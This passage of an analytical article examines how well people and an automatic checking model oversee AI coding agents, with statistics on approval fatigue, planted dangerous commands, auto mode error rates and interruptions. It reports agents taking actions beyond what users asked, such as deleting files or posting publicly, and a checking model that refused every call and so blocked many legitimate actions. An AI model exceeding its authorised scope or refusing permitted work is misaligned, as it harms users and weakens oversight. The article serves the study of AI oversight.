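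The approval share also leaves out every action that ran without a permission request. In June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had rules that allowed all or nearly all commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. Suppose 1,000 actions would normally need approval, saved rules allow 600 of them, and the user refuses 12 of the other 400. The approval share is 97%, but the user was asked about only 40% of the actions.

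A high approval share is ambiguous even for requests that users see. Each group below receives 10,000 requests, including 300 for actions the users would not want. The careful users read every request, while the inattentive users refuse 3% at random.

| | Careful users | Inattentive users |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted actions refused | 285 | 9 |
| Unwanted actions approved | 15 | 291 |
| Wanted actions refused | 15 | 291 |
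| Approval share | 97% | 97% |

A later review of the same actions would distinguish the two groups. Reviewers who know the task, but not what the user decided, would judge random samples of refusals and approvals from each group. Among 100 refusals per group, they would find about 95 unwanted actions in the careful group and three in the inattentive group. Among 1,000 approvals per group, they would find one or two unwanted actions in the careful group and 30 in the inattentive group.

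Anthropic suspects that many people approve requests by reflex, and points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which shows that people do refuse some requests. But a plan can be unsatisfactory in more ways than a routine command can, so attentive users would also reject plans more often than commands.

Some users read a request and still can't tell what the command would do, so paying more attention would not be enough to help them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative,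 so at least six involved both problems.

### Requests with a known right answer

Anthropic tested attention directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

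| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention the more requests they receive. But testers approved about 83% of the commands even early in a session, so fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses. Testers may also have cared less about the study's test environment than they would about their own files.

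Developers' accounts of their own behavior sound more careful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. Respondents could choose several answers. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 77% said they pay more attention to requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so a company should calculate the approval share for these requests separately.

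*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) scored approvals against a reference answer. In one part of the experiment, 34 people who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant and approved or refused each of its 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. Participants approved 94% of the necessary actions and 96 of the 238 requests to go beyond the tasks (40%, 95% confidence interval about 34–47%). This interval somewhat understates the uncertainty because the same 34 people made all the decisions.

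These participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because each request described the action in plain language. They also made only 18 decisions, and more than a third of the requests were ones to refuse. People may look more closely when bad requests are common.

The reference answer can also be stricter than the user. In Yan's experiment, 88% of this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to, and 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Some of those who allowed the call may have welcomed it. A later review should therefore record whether an action went beyond the request and whether the user minded.

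### How often auto mode is wrong

Auto mode lets Claude read files and edit project files without a check, and sends riskier actions such as shell commands to the checking model. The check has two stages, like Anthropic's weapons classifiers, and its second stage reasons before deciding. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In March 2026, Anthropic's engineers tested the check on real actions. On 10,000 actions from staff sessions, the second stage reduced the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the false-negative rate, the share of dangerous actions allowed, from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

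The 17% corresponds to about nine actions, and its 95% confidence interval is 9–30%. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic found its cases in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

An independent test produced much worse figures. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and compared each decision with the benchmark's list of what the agent was allowed to change. The table shows their results beside Anthropic's, with 95% intervals for the small samples.

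| Test of auto mode | Unwanted actions allowed | Wanted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Staff sessions, March 2026 | 17% of 52 (9–30%) | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Artificial data leaks, March 2026 | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not applicable |
| Planted commands, August 2026 | 11% of 1,053 | Not given |
| Yang and colleagues, original requests | 54% of 24 (35–72%) | 37% of 52 (25–50%) |
| Yang and colleagues, limits added to requests | 8% of 24 (2–26%) | 2% of 52 (0–10%) |

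In the independent test, auto mode blocked 46% of the unwanted actions and 37% of the wanted ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It allowed 13 of the 24 unwanted actions. When the researchers sent the same 24 through the check twice more, it allowed 10 and then 16, so the checking model can reach different decisions about the same action.

Many of the misses involved rules that nobody had told the model. For instance, the benchmark allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the user's request to delete old experiment files didn't mention this limit. Across three companies' agents, 132 of 143 unwanted actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the output of earlier commands. When the researchers added the limits to the requests, Claude Code's check made far fewer errors of both kinds. Some of the 54% therefore reflects incomplete instructions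 rather than poor judgment, although real users leave out such limits too.

The gap between 0.4% and 37% for wanted actions probably also reflects the kind of work, since staff sessions contain many routine commands, while these tasks involved deleting, restarting or cancelling something. A false-positive rate from ordinary programming would be a poor guide for a team that manages servers.

### Counts of stopped actions

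The software company Gusto found an automatic denial in roughly 10% of its Claude Code sessions. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, presents this as evidence that the check is useful. However, wrongful blocks alone could produce the same figure. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.996²⁶).

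Changing the checking model can also increase the number of blocked actions without improving judgment. Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's usual checking model with the more capable Claude Opus 5.5, and the number of unwanted actions allowed fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But Opus 5.5 had refused to answer every time the second stage called it. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so a log that recorded only "blocked" would make the change look like better protection. In a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, the number blocked rose from 23 to 134.

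Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manual sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison across all sessions also depends on how often each kind of session gets flagged, which Anthropic doesn't report. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode, at 0.072% of all sessions compared with 0.063%.

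### Approval and interruption with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervised Claude Code before auto mode existed.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

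Anthropic's explanation is that newer users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This fits the survey by Salerno and colleagues, in which 69% of respondents said they interrupt or redirect agents.

The figures don't prove that individual people changed in this way. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, and they may have been more trusting from the start. The comparison also depends on turn length. If experienced users' turns last twice as long, their 9% per turn is a slightly lower rate per hour of work than newer users' 5%.

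Users can interrupt Claude for reasons other than safety. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone.

### Why interruptions may fall

Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. This suggests people stepped in less because Claude's work had improved. But Claude itself judged whether the tasks succeeded, and the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention average covers all sessions.

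When users interrupt Claude Code less often, a company can't tell from interruption logs alone whether the work has improved, users trust it more, or they are paying less attention. It would need to log other data too, including results.

| Possible reason for fewer interruptions | What else to log |
|---|---|
| Better work | Tasks that pass independent tests, and changes that users later undo |
| More trust | Whether users still inspect the changes when Claude has finished |
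| Less attention | Time spent on each request, and unwanted actions that reviewers find later |
| Easier tasks | The type and difficulty of each task |
| Fewer requests for approval | The permission mode of each session |

Time spent on a request is only a rough guide to how carefully a user reviewed it, because an expert may judge a familiar command in a second. In the same survey, 52% of respondents said they check the result after the agent finishes, but neither the approval share nor the interruption rate includes these checks.

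The permission mode matters because companies use "interruption" in two senses. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, mainly because it pauses less often for approval. In the study of experienced users, an interruption meant that a person stepped in. Switching to auto mode can therefore greatly reduce pauses for approval while people step in as often as before, or more often.
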